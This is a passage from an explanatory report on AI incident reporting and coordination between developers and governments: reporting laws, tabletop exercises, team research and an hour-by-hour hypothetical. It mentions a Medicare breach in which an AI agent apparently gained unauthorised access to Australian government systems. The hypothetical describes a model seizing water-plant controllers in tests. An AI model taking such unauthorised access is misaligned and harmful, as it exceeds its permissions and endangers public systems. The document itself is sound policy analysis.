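Whichever account is correct, the dispute could affect whether other staff volunteer information. Employees have to trust the receiver to interpret a message correctly, as Hoeft proposed, but they also have to believe that their employer won't object to their sending it. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Staff who don't know which messages the company found unacceptable may ask permission before sending each one, or say nothing. Nobody has measured such an effect at OpenAI.

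A written agreement could reduce the uncertainty, for example by allowing named employees to give an evaluator test results, descriptions of failures and the model's relevant records without asking permission, while requiring approval for passwords or working attack code. This is an inference from the research on teams and from one disputed case. The agreement would not help if the disagreement were about whether the company wanted the evaluator to have this information.

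### Laws that require developers to volunteer information

The *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing. A developer might voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or on early findings from its own safety tests. Incident-reporting laws require developers to send some information before an official knows to ask for it.

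California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An accompanying voluntary code of practice suggests two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These are the limits as first adopted, and later amendments may have changed some of them.

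Deadlines like these would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If a 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. A 15-day limit would have brought the report forward by 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because the time limit starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

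The laws might not have covered the breach. California's definition concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and certain kinds of deception by a model, so access to some health-spending data probably falls outside it. A report under California's law would also have gone to a state agency, which might not have told Services Australia. The Australian government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027.

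Newly discovered capabilities are another gap. If a developer finds that its model can do something dangerous but the model hasn't yet done it outside a test, there may be no incident to report. California requires the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but by default only every three months. Officials who need to hear about a discovery overnight would depend on the developer's goodwill or a prior agreement.

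If broader duties required developers to report every odd result within a day, officials would have too much information to sort through, like a tactical action officer whose coordinator reads out every speed on the screen. A law can ask for a short first notice and a fuller report later, so that officials hear about a problem before the developer has finished investigating it.

### What participants in crisis exercises asked for

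Governments and companies have rehearsed such situations in tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would handle an invented crisis. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants wanted agreed thresholds for escalation. Without clear triggers for treating an AI incident as a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also wanted crisis plans, communication channels and institutions to coordinate the government's response.

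Two organisations can make part of a decision before an emergency by agreeing on a threshold. If they have agreed that a model breaking into a certain kind of system requires a call, the person who sees that result at night doesn't have to work out whether an official would want to know. People in different organisations can write down what members of a small team can learn about each other from experience.

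RAND's participants also discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with small groups of trusted countries or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses through one such trusted relationship. A threshold can't settle how widely to share, because the answer depends on who could use the information and for what.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two AI exercises with companies, federal agencies and international participants. The first brought more than 50 AI experts together for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, Firstpost reported, and dealt with how governments and companies could share information about current threats. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident. The second tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC)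 Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

These exercises are good evidence of what participants thought they lacked, but much weaker evidence that a playbook or a threshold would improve a real response, since neither account compares groups with and without one. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also proposed working with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents, so there is at least some demand for shared procedures on both sides.

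### How far the research on teams applies

Most of the experiments on implicit coordination involved two to five people with fixed roles, one goal and a task they had practised. A company's incident response group is much like these teams, and so is a pair of liaison officers, one at the company and one at an agency, who speak every week and know what the other's organisation can do. OpenAI's email to a public inbox does not fit this pattern because it was closer to a first contact between strangers.

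Developers and officials may also have different goals. In Urban's experiment, every student wanted to shoot down the targets, so nobody gained anything by hiding one. A developer, however, may want to protect its reputation, trade secrets or position in a lawsuit, and an agency may want to keep a weakness secret while its own networks are exposed. A silent teammate in an experiment is probably busy or has nothing to report, but officials also have to consider that a silent company may be withholding information.

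This makes it risky for officials to rely on anticipation alone. A liaison officer who has worked with a company for two years may predict well what its engineers will send but still fail to predict what its lawyers will hold back, because the two organisations can share knowledge of the task and still have different interests.

The research also applies better to carrying out a decision than to making one. Once a company and an agency have agreed to restrict access to a model, engineers can change the permissions, security staff can preserve the logs and the liaison officer can tell the agency when each step is complete, largely without asking one another. But the decision to restrict access may depend on how a minister weighs a possible attack against the needs of the hospitals and businesses that use the model. Someone who acts on a guess about the minister's judgment, instead of asking,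 takes the decision away from the minister.

In the studies of medical students, practice reduced talk mainly where the work was predictable. A company and an agency could rehearse whom to call, on which line and with what facts until notification became routine, but they could not rehearse the content of a discovery that nobody had expected. According to Marles, the Medicare breach was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems.

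### A dangerous capability, hour by hour

A hypothetical case shows how these distinctions might work. No one has tested its arrangements between a developer and a government, so the recommendations are inferences from the research on teams, the 2026 cases and the exercises.

A developer and its national cybersecurity agency have signed an agreement that requires the developer to notify the agency within two hours of confirming that an unreleased model took control of equipment used in essential services, without human help, in more than half of its attempts. The developer's lawyers have approved a form for the first notice. Each side has a duty officer the other can reach at any hour, and the two officers have met.

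At 1 am, an automated test finishes. In an isolated copy of a water plant's control system, the model has taken over the controller in nine out of ten attempts. The testing software sends the researcher on call an alert with the original logs and a summary.

**2 am.** The researcher repeats the test from scratch, and the model succeeds in four out of five attempts. The result is over the threshold, so the researcher calls the company's duty officer without having to decide whether it's serious enough to wake anyone. The duty officer stops further tests and cuts access to the model from 60 people to 5. The company has the authority to take both steps alone and can reverse them later.

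At 3 am, the duty officer telephones the agency on a secure line and sends the form. It lists what the model did, how often, on which equipment and who has access, and gives 5 am as the time of the next update. It also lists what the company doesn't know, such as whether the attack works on equipment in real plants. The agency's officer repeats back the name of the controller and the number of attempts, because a mistake in either could send people to protect the wrong equipment.

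Without the agreement, the agency's officer might have had to ask for nine facts one by one. If the company's lawyers took 40 minutes to clear each answer and handled them in sequence, the last would arrive six hours later. With the agreement, the officer has all nine by 3 am and can spend the time on questions nobody foresaw.

At 4 am, the agency's officer says that most water plants use version 6 of the control software. According to the summary, the company tested version 6, but the researcher remembers installing version 7. The duty officer asks the researcher to check the original log, which lists version 7, so the agency now knows that the danger to real plants is still unproven.

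By 5 am, the researcher has tested version 6, and the model succeeded in two out of five attempts. That is below the threshold but not reassuring, and with only five attempts the true rate could be much higher or lower. The duty officer gives the agency the exact result instead of saying that version 6 is "less vulnerable".

The manufacturer of the controller now has to know, so that it can start work on a fix. The company and the agency might each assume that the other will call. The duty officer therefore says, "You will call the manufacturer, and we will send them nothing until you tell us." The agency's officer repeats this and names the person who will call, and the duty officer confirms that the name is right.

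At 6 am, a company executive suggests deleting the model so that nobody can steal it. Deletion is irreversible, would destroy the best means of testing a fix and could also destroy evidence. An engineer who anticipated the order and deleted the model before being told to could do serious damage. The duty officer asks who has the authority to order the deletion, which copies it would include and whether the agency needs one preserved. The chief executive decides to keep a single copy offline, and the engineer repeats the instruction before carrying it out.

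At 7 am, the agency wants to brief an allied government whose water plants use the same controller. The company can say which details would help an attacker, but it can't decide what the agency tells its allies. The agency's officer tells the company once the briefing is over, so that the company doesn't accidentally contact the ally first with a different account.

At 8 am, a minister and the chief executive join a call to decide whether to warn the plants before a fix exists. A warning would let operators disconnect the equipment, but with hundreds of plants involved it would probably leak, and attackers might learn where to look. The participants need to discuss this because they may disagree about the risks even if they agree about the facts. Afterwards, one person states the decision, who will carry it out and when the public will be told, and the people responsible repeat back their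 parts.

Officials' needs during these hours fall into two groups, according to whether the developer can simply send the information or somebody has to confirm it:

| What officials need to know | What the developer can volunteer under the agreement | What someone has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Test results, number of attempts, original logs | Which version the developer tested, and any other disputed fact |
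| Who could misuse it | Number of people with access, known copies | A claim that nobody else has a copy |
| What the company is doing | Reversible steps, such as pausing tests | Irreversible steps, such as deletion |
| Who is in charge | Names and numbers of duty staff | Who has the authority to decide for each side |
| Who else knows | People already informed | Who will tell the manufacturer, allies and the public, and when |

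People can send most messages in the middle column without discussion. A shared form gives them much of the help that Tom and Bill get from familiarity when they work with their hose. Confirmations take more time, but there are few of them. Repeating back an instruction might take 15 seconds, so even 20 confirmations would take only five minutes of a seven-hour night.

This case is easier than many real ones would be, because the company noticed the capability during a test, the agreement happened to cover it, and both sides wanted to protect the plants. If the model had shown an ability that nobody had thought to list, the researcher at 2 am would have had no threshold to apply. The agreement could include a rule that if two people on duty disagree about whether the agency would want to know, they call the agency and ask.
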